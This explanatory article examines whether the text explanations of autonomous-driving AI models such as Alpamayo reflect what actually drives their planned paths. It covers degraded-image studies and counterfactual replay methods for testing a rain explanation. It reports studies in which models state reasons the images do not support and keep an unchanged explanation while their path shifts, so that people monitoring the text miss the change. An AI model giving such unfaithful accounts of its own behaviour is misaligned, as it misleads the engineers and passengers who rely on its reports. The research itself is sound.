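An explanation usually contains a decision and a reason, as in "slow down because cones block the lane". The experiments mostly changed the decision, or both together, so they provide much less evidence that the reason matters. In the simulator, "stop for the pedestrian" and "stop for the stationary car" gave different reasons for the same decision and shortened Alpamayo 1.5's path by similar amounts, 0.35 m and 0.39 m. The word "stop" could account for most of that shortening. To test the reason, researchers would need to keep the decision the same and change only what follows "because".

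Even if the path depends on the whole sentence, something else made the model write that sentence. On the suburban route in CARLA, Alpamayo 1.5 repeatedly got stuck on an empty road while its text mentioned speed bumps and animals that were not there. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted a sentence saying the road was clear, the model completed the route in every trial. The original text had evidently helped hold the car back. But "I stopped for an animal" would have been a poor explanation, because there was no animal and the likely cause was that the model misread unfamiliar images.

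Errors of this kind also occur in scenes reconstructed from real drives. Yu and colleagues judged 50 of 150 texts from Alpamayo 1.5 unreliable, and 43 of those 50 made claims about the scene that the images did not support. In one, the model wrote that it was keeping its distance from a vehicle directly ahead, but the vehicle was in the next lane. Even if such a text helps determine the car's path, the reason it gives is wrong.

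A late reaction is harder to explain from the text because the important event is something the model failed to write. Suppose the invented car's log contains "keep lane since the road ahead is clear" at 120 m from the cones and "slow down because cones block the lane" at 90 m. An engineer replaces the earlier sentence with the later one, reruns the model from 120 m, and finds that it now brakes at once. The text therefore contributed to the late braking. Neither sentence mentions rain, although rain may be why the model wrote that the road was clear. The layout of the cones or a lorry blocking the view could have led to the same sentence. Editing the text cannot show which of these was the cause, because the cause lies in how the model interpreted the images.

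If the passenger later asks the model why it braked so late, it may answer that rain delayed detection. The model would be writing that answer after generating the path, so the answer could not have influenced the braking. Even if tests showed that the reasoning in the log influenced the path, that result would not apply to the later answer.

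## What happens to explanations when the cameras see poorly?

Editing a model's text can show whether the text affects the path, but the invented car's trouble may have begun in its camera images. Researchers can test this by degrading the images, for example with artificial fog, without editing the text. The model then produces new stated reasoning and a new path, which the researchers compare with those it produced from clear images. If poor visibility changed the car's behaviour, a faithful explanation should reflect that in some way.

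### Fog, darkness and noise

In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested Alpamayo R1 on 1,996 recorded scenes. Both work at NVIDIA, which makes the model. They degraded each scene in eight ways: four strengths of random pixel noise, darker images, brighter images, light fog and heavy fog. They counted an explanation as changed if even one word differed from the model's explanation for the clear images.

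Heavy fog changed 33.8% of explanations but made the planned paths only slightly less accurate. On clear images, the displacement error between the planned path and the human driver's path averaged 2.00 m, and heavy fog added 0.09 m. The paths may have moved more than that, because a path that shifts from 1 m left of the human driver's to 1 m right of it has the same error.

The researchers therefore also measured how far each path moved from the one the model had planned on clear images. Over all eight conditions, the average was 21.8 m where the explanation changed and 4.1 m where it did not. These figures are not average distances. Each path has 64 points, and the measure is a norm over the whole path:

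D = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + d₆₄²)

Each d is the distance between matching points of the two paths. If every pair of points were 1 m apart, D would be 8 m, so dividing D by 8 gives a typical gap. This gap is about 2.7 m where the explanation changed and 0.5 m where it did not. The ratio is still about five to one, but the movement is much smaller than a reader might assume from "21.8 m".

Priyadershi and Frtunikj treat any D above 5 m as unsafe and say it is enough to carry a car across several lanes at motorway speed. But by their formula, two paths that separate steadily reach a D of 5 m when their ends are 1.1 m apart, which is less than the width of a lane. The table shows their results for five of the eight conditions.

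| Images | Explanations changed | Added displacement error | Paths with D above 5 m | Share of those paths with a changed explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest noise | 18.1% | 0.01 m | 18.8% | 78.7% |
| Light fog | 16.9% | 0.06 m | 18.1% | 76.5% |
| Heavy fog | 33.8% | 0.09 m | 47.3% | 60.0% |
| Darker | 39.0% | 0.05 m | 51.7% | 63.5% |
| Heaviest noise | 52.7% | 0.30 m | 70.6% | 63.3% |

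### How much could be chance?

Alpamayo chooses each word partly at random, favoring more likely words. A number called the seed determines the sequence of random draws. Priyadershi and Frtunikj reset the seed before every run and conclude that random variation did not contribute to the changes.

However, the same draw can produce a different word. In an invented example, the model gives "keep" a 51% chance and "slow" a 49% chance, and the draw falls at 50, so it writes "keep". If faint noise in the images shifts the odds to 49% and 51%, even without hiding anything on the road, the same draw produces "slow", and the rest of the sentence follows from that word.

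The results suggest that this happened often. The mildest noise, which imitates that of an ordinary camera sensor, had no measurable effect on path accuracy but changed 18.1% of explanations, slightly more than light fog did. Perhaps half of the changes under heavy fog would have occurred with almost any small disturbance to the images.

Chance could also help explain the five-to-one ratio. If stopping and continuing are almost equally likely in a scene, a tiny disturbance can change both the explanation and the path. Under the mildest noise, paths with a changed explanation moved 12.8 times as far as the others, compared with 2.7 times under the heaviest noise, which moved many paths whether or not the explanation changed. Explanations also change much more easily in some scenes than in others. *When and How Severely* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026), a follow-up using the same data, reports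 that 26.5% of scenes kept the same explanation under all eight conditions, while 2.5% changed it every time.

Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026), in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, measured the effect of the seed directly by running Alpamayo R1 three times on each of 100 scenes, changing only the seed. In 88 scenes, the three explanations were not all the same, so at least two of the three possible pairs differed. Two runs on identical clear images therefore gave different explanations between 59% and 88% of the time. Even the heaviest noise in the NVIDIA study, with the seed reset, changed a smaller share of explanations.

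### Silent failures

Mayumu and colleagues then blurred the front camera's images and covered a tenth of each one with a rectangle. In 38 of 265 usable runs (14.3%), the path changed but the explanation stayed the same. They call these cases silent failures, because anyone monitoring only the explanations would miss them. Both the path and the explanation changed in 221 runs, only the explanation changed in five, and neither changed in one.

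Chance could have produced much of this result. The explanation changed in 85% of the runs, which is within the range that a new random seed can produce without any blur. The path is also partly random, because Alpamayo's action head builds it from random noise. When Mayumu and colleagues generated two paths from the same degraded images, the paths had an average spread of 0.98 m. Mayumu and colleagues do not report how often the path changed between runs on clear images, or how far it had to move to count as changed.

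"Failure" is also a strong word for these cases. A car that slows down because it can see less is behaving sensibly, even if its explanation stays the same. The same explanation can fit many paths, since "keep distance to the lead vehicle" describes both gentle and firm braking.

Still, the NVIDIA study found similar cases with the seed reset. Under heavy fog, 47.3% of paths moved beyond the 5 m threshold, and the explanation stayed word for word the same in 40% of those cases, or about 19% of all scenes. Even if the invented car's log contained exactly the sentence the model would have written on a dry day, rain could still have changed the car's path.

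The results also depend on how researchers score a match between text and path. On clear images, Mayumu and colleagues report that the path matched every stated nudge and intention to keep lane, but only 62.1% of stated stops. Manalu and colleagues found that the same model's path ended on its stated side in 59 of 121 scenes, which is close to chance, although their rule can mistake a bend in the road for a contradiction. Mayumu and colleagues give numerical rules for stopping, decelerating and turning, but none for nudging or keeping lane, so it is unclear what would have counted as a mismatch for those two actions. Their perfect scores there may only mean that the rule was easy to pass.

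Their rule for stopping seems too strict, because it requires the car to be almost stationary by the end of the planned path. If the invented car detected the cones at 150 m and braked at a gentle 2.3 m/s², it would still be travelling at about 10 m/s at the end of Alpamayo's 6.4 s path. A "stop" explanation would then count as a mismatch even though the car was stopping properly.

### A warning that does not name its cause

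A changed explanation can still be a warning sign. In heavy fog in the NVIDIA study, 84% of changed explanations came with a path change above the 5 m threshold. But the test compared each foggy image with a clear version of the same moment, which a car on the road would not have. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest instead looking for abrupt changes in the explanation from one frame to the next, though they have not yet tested this.

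Even a reliable alarm would not identify the cause. Rain might change the hypothetical car's stated reasoning from "slow down because cones block the lane" to "keep lane since the road ahead is clear". Neither sentence mentions rain, and someone who read only the second would believe the model had a good view of an empty road.

The amount of rewording also doesn't indicate how much the path moved. Among the changed explanations in the follow-up, the correlation between word overlap and path movement was −0.027, effectively zero.

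The two NVIDIA papers also disagree about how the explanations changed. *Lost in Fog* reports negligible simple paraphrasing, because 98.9% of changed explanations altered an action word or a reference to an object. The follow-up says that 71% kept the same type of action, and calls these surface rewrites. Both percentages can be correct if many explanations kept the action but referred to a different object. Such a change could matter a great deal to an investigator, because the object is often the stated reason for the action. Counting changed words can't show whether the model gave a new reason or used another name for the same car.

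Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge that the link between text and path is only a correlation. When they cut the reasoning off after a single token (a word or part of one), the average displacement error rose from 2.06 m to 2.33 m, with similar increases on clear and degraded images. Writing the text therefore seems to help the model plan, but this test can't separate the effect of the text's content from the effect of the extra computation.

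### Do models report that they see poorly?

The most useful explanation for the invented car's passenger might be "I cannot see the road well." Priyadershi and Frtunikj found no such warning in Alpamayo R1's output, which described the lane ahead as clear with essentially the same confidence whether or not the images were degraded. This may be partly because its training text explains what human drivers did, and a driver can see clearly through a clean windscreen even when the camera's view is blurred.

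Models that answer questions about driving images, without controlling a car, have a similar problem. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested 12 such models on DriveBench, a benchmark they introduced in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*. They degraded the images in 15 ways, including adding artificial rain and water splashes, and also tried completely black images. GPT-4o's answers about planning scored 75.8 out of 100 on clear images, 75.4 on degraded ones and 73.2 on black ones. People answered noticeably less accurately when the images were degraded.

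The models could often answer sensibly from general knowledge or from clues in the question, such as which camera showed an object and where in the picture it appeared. Another language model scored the answers and gave credit for good explanations, which may have hidden some of the drop in quality. On multiple-choice questions about what was in the scene, the largest Qwen2-VL model fell from 60.0% correct with an image to 23.5% without one, but GPT-4o scored 59.0% with an image and 59.5% without.

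Xie and colleagues found that the models could often recognise the degradation but acknowledged it only when prompted. If the question mentioned it, as in "the snowy day", most models became less accurate, and some replied that they could not tell. When asked directly what was wrong with an image, GPT-4o identified weather and lighting problems 57% of the time, and a smaller Qwen2-VL model 77%.

If a model mentions rain only when asked about it, its answer may depend as much on the question as on the images. Asking the same question about dry scenes would be one way to check. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) gives some reason to suspect that the question influences the answer. On its questions about bad weather, every model scored higher on night scenes than on clear daytime scenes, although daytime scenes are easier to see. At night, the right answer to a question about slowing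 down or using headlights is usually yes. One model, Moondream, scored only 36.6% on clear scenes because it tended to answer yes there too.

DriveBench's models are now old, but confidence scores from newer models are not a dependable warning of wrong answers either. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including Alpamayo 1.5, with artificial glare, fog, blur and lens obstructions. It measured how well a score for each model's uncertainty separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. On one set of questions about street scenes, Alpamayo 1.5 scored 51.7 on clear images, 52.3 in fog and 60.5 with an obstructed lens.

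*ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings made in real rain, sleet, snow and fog. Some of its questions are about whether a particular sensor can observe an object fully, partly or not at all, which is close to what an engineer would want to know about the cones. In rain, GPT-5 answered 39.1% of these questions correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro 52.1%, though the researchers had used Gemini to refine the reference answers, which may have favoured it. Alpamayo 1.5 got 7.3% right in rain and 13.9% in normal weather. Guessing among three levels should score much higher, so Alpamayo probably had trouble with the answer format or with lidar and radar data shown as pictures.

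Yet Alpamayo 1.5 chose the cautious action in 99.6% of questions about what to do in poor visibility. A model could achieve this by always picking the most cautious answer, without identifying what was wrong. Such caution could prevent a crash, but it would not help anyone learn afterwards what the sensors had missed.

Training can apparently improve a model's judgement of what its sensors can see. Yan and colleagues trained a small model on questions of this kind, and its score in rain rose from 39.1% to 64.7%. However, the training and test questions had the same form, and the model does not drive a car. It is therefore unclear whether a driving VLA's stated reasoning would include this information without being asked for it.

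### From fog to rain

Neither study of Alpamayo R1 used rain. Mayumu and colleagues say their blur and rectangle imitate rain, fog and sensor problems, but a fixed rectangle is a poor substitute for raindrops, which move and distort the picture. The heavy fog in the NVIDIA study corresponds to visibility of about 100 m, so a human driver would also have struggled to see cones at 150 m.

Guo and Song (2026), in *Hidden Hazards*, did include artificial rain in tests of three other driving VLAs, though they measured only the planned paths. They also ran each clear scene twice with AutoVLA to see how much its results varied by chance. On clear images, 16.1% of AutoVLA's planned paths would have hit another road user. Artificial fog raised this to 20.2%, but artificial rain raised it only to 16.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fog results are therefore a poor substitute for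 rain results.

The effect also depended on which part of the image was degraded. A dark, blurred disc over the nearest hazard raised AutoVLA's collision rate to 20.9%, while the same disc on the far side of the image left it at 16.9%. In most of the added collisions, the car planned to travel further than it had with a clear view. Another model, Qwen-Drive, slowed down when the disc hid the hazard. A drop of water over the cones could therefore affect a car's driving much more than the same drop over the verge, and two cars could react in opposite ways.

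Real rain gave mixed results. AutoVLA planned paths that would cause a collision in 35.5% of 186 rainy scenes, compared with 15.7% of ordinary daytime scenes. Qwen-Drive's rate was lower in rain (1.1%) than in ordinary daytime scenes (3.5%). The rainy scenes also had different roads and traffic, so these differences can't be attributed to rain alone. The planned paths also didn't affect what the cameras saw next, as they would in a moving car. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) found that testing a model alone on degraded camera images is of limited use for predicting how the whole system will drive.

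The small average effect of artificial rain also hides larger effects in individual scenes. When Guo and Song reran AutoVLA on the same clear images, the outcome changed between collision and no collision in five of 688 scenes. With artificial rain, it changed in 57 scenes, with 30 gaining a collision and 27 losing one. Some of these changes may be unrelated to what the rain hid, since the disc placed away from the hazard changed the outcome in 33 scenes. Rain could therefore have caused a particular late reaction even though its average effect is close to zero, but a changed outcome in a single rerun isn't enough to show that it did.

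## How can the rain explanation be tested by replaying the drive?

In counterfactual replay, an engineer runs the recorded drive through the car's software again with something changed, such as removing the rain, and checks whether the car still brakes late. A single edited rerun proves little, but the engineer can learn much more by repeating the reruns and changing one thing at a time.

A quicker approach is to show an AI model a video of the failure and ask for the cause. *CorrectAD* (2025) gives a model six camera views of a collision and the planned path, and asks whether the foreground, the background or the weather caused it. This may be good enough for sorting large numbers of failures. But the model doesn't rerun the driving software, so its answer is only a plausible interpretation of the video, and the prompt already lists weather as one of three possible causes.

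### Reproducing the original drive

The engineer first needs the raw sensor data. A list of detected objects is not enough, because the test has to show what perception would have done with different images. The replay also needs the exact software version, the map the car was using, the sensor calibration, and timestamps showing when each frame reached each part of the system. (Whether anyone had a duty to keep all this is a separate, legal question.)

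Timestamps matter because small failures in early modules often show up only in later ones, as *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) notes. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes a tool that turns a recording into one time-aligned trace of every module's output, then classifies each inconsistency as a source fault, a propagated effect, a compensatory response or an incidental anomaly. In the invented drive, the source fault might be that the cones appeared late on the perception module's list, and the hard braking might be a compensatory response.

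That analysis uses only the incident recording, as does *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026). The paper contrasts this approach with tools such as ROCAS, which repeatedly reruns a scenario while changing software and physical parameters, and so needs a scenario it can replay. Working from the recording saves a lot of effort, but the wet logs are identical in Case A (braking on detection) and Case B (slow recognition of the closure), so the engineer has to rerun the drive to tell them apart.

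The engineer should first replay the drive without changing anything. If the replay is sound, perception will again confirm the cones at 90 m and the planner will again decide to brake there. The engineer should repeat this perhaps 20 times, because some planners use random numbers and small timing differences can affect which frames the software processes. If the planner brakes at 90 m in some runs and at 140 m in others, chance may account for much of the late braking. If it never brakes late, the replay lacks something that mattered on the road, possibly an overloaded computer that dropped frames, which would also be a rival to the rain explanation.

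A recording shows only what the cameras saw from the path the car actually took. The two versions of the drive share that path until the first decision to brake, so a replay can show when the car would first have decided to brake. It cannot show how the rest of the manoeuvre would have gone. If the changed software brakes at 150 m, every later frame comes from a position that the car would not yet have reached.

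### When did the cones come into view?

Before editing anything, someone should mark in the raw frames when the first cone became visible and when the row could first be recognised as crossing the lane. This person should not know when the car braked, since hindsight can affect what people and models find in a scene. They can locate the cones in the last frames, where they are large and clear, and work backwards to where the cones must have been in the earlier ones.

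These labels can settle the question with little effort. Suppose a lorry hid all the cones until the car was 95 m away. Without rain, the car could have detected them at most 5 m sooner, or 0.2 s sooner at 25 m/s. Rain would then explain very little of the late braking.

Suppose instead that a person can pick out the cones in the wet images from 130 m. The perception software confirmed them at 90 m, 1.6 s later than a person could have seen them. Rain may still have caused that delay, because a detector can fail on images that people find easy to read.

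### Removing the rain from the recording

The most direct form of the test is to remove the rain from the original images, because this keeps the same road, cones and traffic. Many removal programs deal only with falling streaks. *Controllable Weather Synthesis and Removal with Video Diffusion Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a generative model that also removes puddles and cloud. For rain, people asked to choose the video with the least visible weather preferred the new model's output to that of two older specialised programs in 80% and 87% of comparisons. The older programs often returned a video almost identical to the original.

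*Semi-Supervised State-Space Model with Dynamic Stacking Filter for Real-World Video Deraining* (2025) similarly reports that, in its examples of real rain, only its own method removed the streaks. An engineer who tries to remove the rain and sees no change in the braking should therefore first check that the rain is gone.

Image quality is also an imperfect guide to how well a detector will perform. *RainDancer* (2026) tested several rain-removal methods, and the one with the best image quality came second on detection, behind one with lower image scores. Detection on its cleaned frames was close to detection on frames that never had rain, and sometimes slightly better. This could be a problem for a replay, because if the cleaned images are easier for the detector than images from a real dry day, the test will exaggerate the effect of the rain.

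A generative model also can't recover what the water completely hid, so it fills the gap with something plausible. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a detector misses a train in dense fog but finds it after their model removes the fog. The model may have strengthened faint traces of the train in the original image, but a detector would respond the same way to a train the model had made up.

They acknowledge that their model struggles at night and doesn't always preserve fine details such as text. A distant cone is also a fine detail. With a hypothetical camera whose focal length is 2,000 pixels, a cone 0.75 m tall is only 10 pixels high at 150 m. The model works on a version of the video that is eight times smaller in each direction, so the cone is little more than one cell high. The edit is therefore least dependable at the distances that matter most for the test.

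One precaution is to run the rain-removal program on dry recordings of the same roadworks. If the perception system detects the cones at 150 m in the original recordings and at 170 m in the processed ones, the program is making cones easier to detect even without rain.

### Adding rain to a dry recording

The engineer could instead start with a recording of a dry drive through the same roadworks and add simulated rain in steps. The cones in the original images are then certain to be real. The engineer can also find how much rain it takes to reduce the detection distance from 150 m to 90 m. If it takes 40 mm/h and a nearby gauge recorded 5 mm/h, the rain explanation looks weak.

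Tijink, Tolstobrov and colleagues (2026) describe a tool for this, CascadeRS, in *Rain Beyond Streaks*. It estimates the distance to each part of the scene and identifies the ground, then adds reflections, puddles, fog and rain streaks in that order, at any of ten intensities. In a survey of 77 people, 61% of the realism ratings for its images were in the top two of five levels. When people ranked images from four rain programs, CascadeRS did best.

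For a replay, it matters more whether software reacts to the artificial rain as it would to real rain. Tijink and colleagues tested three networks, which label each pixel of an image as road, car and so on, on both their artificial rain images and real rainy scenes. One network performed about equally well on both, but the other two did worse on the artificial rain, particularly when it was heavy. An older program drew unrealistic streaks that lowered performance far below its level in real rain. With two other programs, performance stayed close to its level in clear weather. The same car could therefore appear badly affected by rain or hardly affected, depending on which program the engineer used.

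Adding reflections reduced performance much more than streaks alone did, so a test that adds only streaks would probably underestimate the effect of rain. CascadeRS doesn't model drops on the lens, which can nearly disable a detector, and its developers have concentrated on daylight.

*Drive&Gen* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study supported by Waymo, tested more directly how a driving model reacts to generated video. Its generator produces a new video from a description of the scene, including the road map, the positions of road users, the time of day and the weather. For each scene, the driving model planned ten paths from the real video and ten from the generated one. The researchers measured the distance between the two sets, then shuffled the 20 paths into random groups 1,000 times. A scene failed if fewer than 5% of the shuffles produced a larger distance.

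A perfect generator would pass about 95% of scenes. This one passed 69.6% when it reproduced the original conditions and 69.3% when it added rain. The displacement error from the human driver's path was 0.75 m on real video, 0.86 m on generated video in the original conditions, and 0.87 m with rain added. Nearly all of the increase came from regenerating the video, but an engineer who compared only the first and last figures would have blamed it on the rain. The videos were only 128 by 128 pixels, so a cone 150 m away would have covered about one pixel at most.

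### Rebuilding the scene in a simulator

A simulator can produce new images as the car moves, so the engineer can follow the whole manoeuvre. *GSRAIN* (Wang, Zhang and Chen, 2026) reconstructs real street scenes from recordings as large sets of coloured three-dimensional blobs, then adds rain at any rate from 0 to 13 mm/h. It bases the size, speed and number of drops on measurements of real rain.

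UniAD, an end-to-end driving system, drove through two situations in clear weather and in rain. When a vehicle cut in 10 m ahead, UniAD avoided it in clear weather and in rain of 1.2 mm/h, but hit it at 8.5 and 12 mm/h. When it approached a stationary vehicle, it slowed later in rain but never hit the vehicle. Its smallest time to collision was 0.25 s in clear weather, 0.18 s at 8.5 mm/h and 0.25 s at 12 mm/h, so heavier rain was not consistently worse. With only one reported result for each condition, chance could explain much of this pattern.

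The same simulator also lowered detectors' confidence in a distant dark car from 0.6–0.8 to about 0.4, while confidence in a nearby light-coloured car stayed at about 0.85. This is encouraging because rain should affect the detection of distant objects more. But at 8.5 mm/h, the simulator draws individual streaks only within a few metres of the car carrying the camera. Beyond that, it represents rain as a haze of fixed opacity that ends 60 m ahead. Cones 150 m away would therefore appear through less than half as much haze as in real rain.

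Waymo (2026) has announced a generative "world model" that can recreate a recorded drive as camera and lidar data and change the weather on request. A car that uses lidar needs both, because rain would remain in its lidar data if an engineer removed it only from the images. Waymo says that reconstructions like those in *GSRAIN* break down visually when the simulated route departs too far from the recorded one, and that its own model produces better results in such cases. Waymo supports this with example videos but gives no measurements of how closely they match what would have happened.

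In *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave two other world models the start of a simulated drive and a new path for the car, then compared each model's video with what the simulator showed would have happened. The videos often left out the central event, such as another car emerging from a side street. On a scale where 0 means the video matches a world without the event and 1 means it matches the correct world, the models averaged 0.38 and 0.31 over 186 cases.

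The models' input contained no information about the event, which happened later in the recording. Zhang and colleagues therefore follow a three-step method from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. They use the whole recording to work out what the world was like (abduction), change the one thing in question (action), and work out the result (prediction). When they supplied images from the rest of the recording, the scores rose to 0.70 and 0.67. They changed the car's path rather than the weather, but a replay that changes the rain also needs information from the whole recording. A model that received only the first few seconds of the invented drive might generate a convincing dry road with no roadworks on it.

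They also limit their method to roughly the first second after the car's behaviour changes, before other drivers have time to react. The invented car's gentle stop from 25 m/s at 2.3 m/s² would take 11 s. The driver of a van behind would certainly react in that time, and the simulation would need an assumption about how.

### Separating rain from late detection

If removing the rain from the replay makes the car brake sooner, rain probably mattered, but perhaps not by delaying detection. The engineer can check this by changing only the detection. In a modular car, the engineer can add the cones to the perception module's list of detected objects at 150 m and leave the rest of the data from the rainy drive unchanged.

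*MoDitector* (2025) used a similar method in a simulator. It reran failures that it had traced to one module, replacing that module's output with correct output from a chosen moment onwards. Correcting perception prevented 89.2% of the failures traced to it. The rest still occurred because later modules could make unsafe decisions even with correct information. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* reports that failures are often concentrated in the planner, which is another reason to keep investigating after finding that detection was late.

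Combining the two changes gives four runs, which use either wet or rain-free data and either the system's own detection or an artificially early one. The table shows where the invented car would decide to brake under four possible explanations.

| What delayed the braking | Wet, own detection | Wet, early detection | Rain-free, own detection | Rain-free, early detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, by delaying detection (Case A) | 90 m | 150 m | 150 m | 150 m |
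| The planner's slow recognition of the closure (Case B) | 90 m | 90 m | 90 m | 90 m |
| Rain, by delaying recognition of the closure | 90 m | 90 m | 150 m | 150 m |
| Late detection for a reason other than rain | 90 m | 150 m | 90 m | 150 m |

With early detection on wet data, the car brakes at 150 m in Case A but still brakes at 90 m in Case B. This distinguishes the two cases without editing the images, which is a considerable advantage because rain removal can be unreliable at long range.

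The run does not show why detection was late. Faded cones could produce the same result as rain, as the last row shows, and the two causes can be distinguished only with the rain-free data. In the third row, rain caused the late braking, but not in the way "rain delayed detection" claims. Perception might have already detected the cones, with rain blurring them just enough to hide how they lined up.

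The engineer has to make the added early detections realistic. If the added cones form a perfect row across the lane, the planner may recognise the closure much sooner than it would with ordinary detections, and Case B would then look like Case A. A fairer test would copy the cones that perception detected at 150 m on a real dry pass, including the usual errors in their positions.

Real results will often fall between those in the table. If early detection moves the decision from 90 m to 95 m, late detection contributed to the late braking but explains little of it. If neither change has much effect, a broader search may help. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) first identifies which elements of a failed scenario need to change, then searches for the smallest change to those elements that avoids the failure, with a limit of 400 simulation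 runs. In Case B, such a search might point to the layout of the cones.

### Random variation and editing artefacts

The engineer needs to repeat each of the four runs. *Drive&Gen* uses a permutation test that also works for braking distances. Suppose the engineer makes ten wet runs and ten rain-free runs, and the car brakes sooner in every rain-free run than in any wet one. If the rain in the data made no difference, randomly shuffling the "wet" and "rain-free" labels would produce this result only once in 184,756 times, so chance would be a poor explanation.

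The result would still not show whether the missing rain or some other effect of the editing made the difference. One check is to remove the rain from the recording and then add similar rain back. The car should then brake at about 90 m again. If it still brakes at 150 m, the editing has probably made the cones clearer in some way unrelated to rain.

People should also inspect the edited frames. For their object-removal tests, Manalu and colleagues had five annotators rate the output of three editing programs. The best program averaged 4.61 out of 5, and the other two averaged 3.40 and 3.65. The team then discarded scenes in which the edit had left evidence of the object, such as the red glow of a removed vehicle's lights. Rain leaves similar traces, including reflections of brake lights on the road and spray behind a lorry. A car might respond to these even if the edit removes the falling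 rain.

### Comparing other passes at the same site

Other cars with the same software may have driven through the same roadworks in both wet and dry weather. Their unedited recordings can show how often rain led to late detection on similar drives, though not what would have happened on this one.

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity as the probability that an effect would not have occurred without its supposed cause, given that both occurred. For the invented car, this is the probability that it would not have braked late in the dry, given that it braked late in rain.

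Suppose, with invented counts, that cars braked late on 12 of 100 wet passes and 3 of 100 dry ones. Under two assumptions, the probability of necessity is

(0.12 − 0.03) / 0.12 = 0.75

The first assumption is that the wet and dry passes are otherwise comparable, which Tian and Pearl call exogeneity. About 3 of the 100 wet passes would then have involved late braking even without rain. The second assumption is that rain never prevents late braking, which they call monotonicity. Those 3 passes must then be among the 12 that did involve late braking, and the other 9 would not have involved it without rain.

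The estimate is very uncertain because there were so few late brakings. The relative risk is 0.12/0.03 = 4. The standard error of its logarithm is √(1/12 − 1/100 + 1/3 − 1/100), or about 0.63, which gives a 95% range for the relative risk of about 1.2 to 13.7. The probability of necessity is 1 minus the reciprocal of the relative risk, so its range is roughly 0.14 to 0.93. Ten times as many passes with the same proportions would narrow that range to about 0.63 to 0.83.

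Tian and Pearl note that courts have often used a relative risk above 2 as a test of responsibility, which corresponds to a probability of necessity above one half. The estimate of 0.75 passes that test, but the range includes values well below one half.

Monotonicity is doubtful here, because clouds can remove low-sun glare that would have hidden the cones, and some cars slow down in rain. In Guo and Song's tests of AutoVLA, artificial rain removed a collision in almost as many scenes as it added one. If rain sometimes prevents late braking, some of the 88 passes that were not late in the wet might have been late in the dry. More than 9 of the 12 late passes could then have been late only because of the rain. Without monotonicity, 0.75 is the lowest possible value and 1 the highest, before allowing for chance.

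Failure of the first assumption is more worrying, because it can make the estimate too high. Wet passes may also be darker or busier. Suppose that traffic was heavier on the wet days, and that 6 of those 100 passes would have involved late braking even in the dry. Under monotonicity, the rain was then necessary in only 6 of the 12 cases, and the probability falls to 0.50. Tian and Pearl give this correction as a general formula:

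probability of necessity = 0.75 + (0.03 − 0.045) / 0.06 = 0.50

Here, 0.03 is the observed rate on dry passes, and 0.045 is the expected rate if all 200 passes had been dry (9 of 200). The divisor, 0.06, is the share of all passes that were both wet and late. The engineer could estimate the all-dry rate by replaying the wet passes with the rain removed, or by comparing wet and dry passes with similar traffic and light.

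The correction can also be large in the other direction. In an invented example from Tian and Pearl, a drug trial seems to give a probability of 0.125 that the drug caused a patient's death. Combining the trial with records of people who chose for themselves whether to take the drug raises that probability to 1, because patients who were already dying had avoided the drug. A fleet that keeps its cars off the road in heavy rain could create a similar bias.

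Sorting drives into late and not late also discards information, because a car that brakes at 4.0 m/s² and one that barely avoids the cones both count as late. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) extends the method to ordered outcomes, which here could be gentle, firm and emergency braking.

The counts can also help separate Case A from Case B. If the planner's rule delayed braking at this site in all weather, as in Case B, nearly all the dry passes should have been late, but only 3 were. That is strong evidence against Case B, provided the software was the same and the cones stood in the same places. Road crews often move cones, so the engineer would need to check the layout for each day.

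The site comparison and the replay can also be combined. Suppose, again with invented figures, that removing the rain makes the car brake early in 90% of cases where rain was necessary and, because of editing artefacts, in 20% of cases where it was not. Starting from a probability of 0.75 that rain was necessary on this drive, a replay with early braking would raise it to 0.93, and one with late braking would lower it to 0.27. The engineer could estimate both rates by testing the removal program in simulated drives where the cause is known.

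### Systems with no detection step

An end-to-end network has no list that an engineer can add cones to, so the engineer can run only half of the two-by-two test. The engineer can still change the weather in the images and measure when the network first plans to brake.

A local edit can partly replace the missing half. The engineer clears only the small area around the cones, from 150 m onwards, and leaves the rest of each frame wet. As a control, they make a separate edit that clears a same-sized area of the verge instead. If the network brakes early only when the cones are clear, their poor visibility contributed to the late braking. If it also brakes early when only the verge is clear, it may be reacting to the editing.

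Even a clear result would not show whether rain delayed detection or slowed recognition of the closure, because more visible cones would help with both. For such a car, the replay could support the claim that rain delayed its response to the roadworks, but showing that rain delayed detection specifically would require evidence from inside the network.

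## What have incident records shown about official explanations?

A maker that kept the raw recordings of an incident could replay the drive to test an explanation. The public usually gets much less, such as a recall form, a timeline or a company statement. But in several incidents between 2018 and 2026, enough information became public to compare the official explanation with what the car had recorded. None is a documented case of rain delaying the detection of roadworks, but they include a flooded road, poor camera visibility and cars that drove into roadworks.

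### Waymo's roadworks recall

The closest match to the invented example is a recall that Waymo announced in June 2026. Makers report recalls to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, on a standard form. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo lists 13 occasions on which its driverless cars entered freeway roadworks. Six were in Phoenix in April, where the cars drove past ramp-closure signs. Seven were in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, where the cars drove between cones closing a lane.

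Waymo says that the cars in the Bay Area cases wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the roadworks. A particular car could therefore have recognised the roadworks but driven in to avoid something else, or it could have missed them altogether, and the reason may differ among the seven. Waymo does not name the other hazards.

Even "failing to recognize the construction zone" covers two faults. A car may not detect the cones, or it may detect every cone but not infer that the row closes a lane, as in Case B. An engineer would have to know which fault occurred before deciding what to repair.

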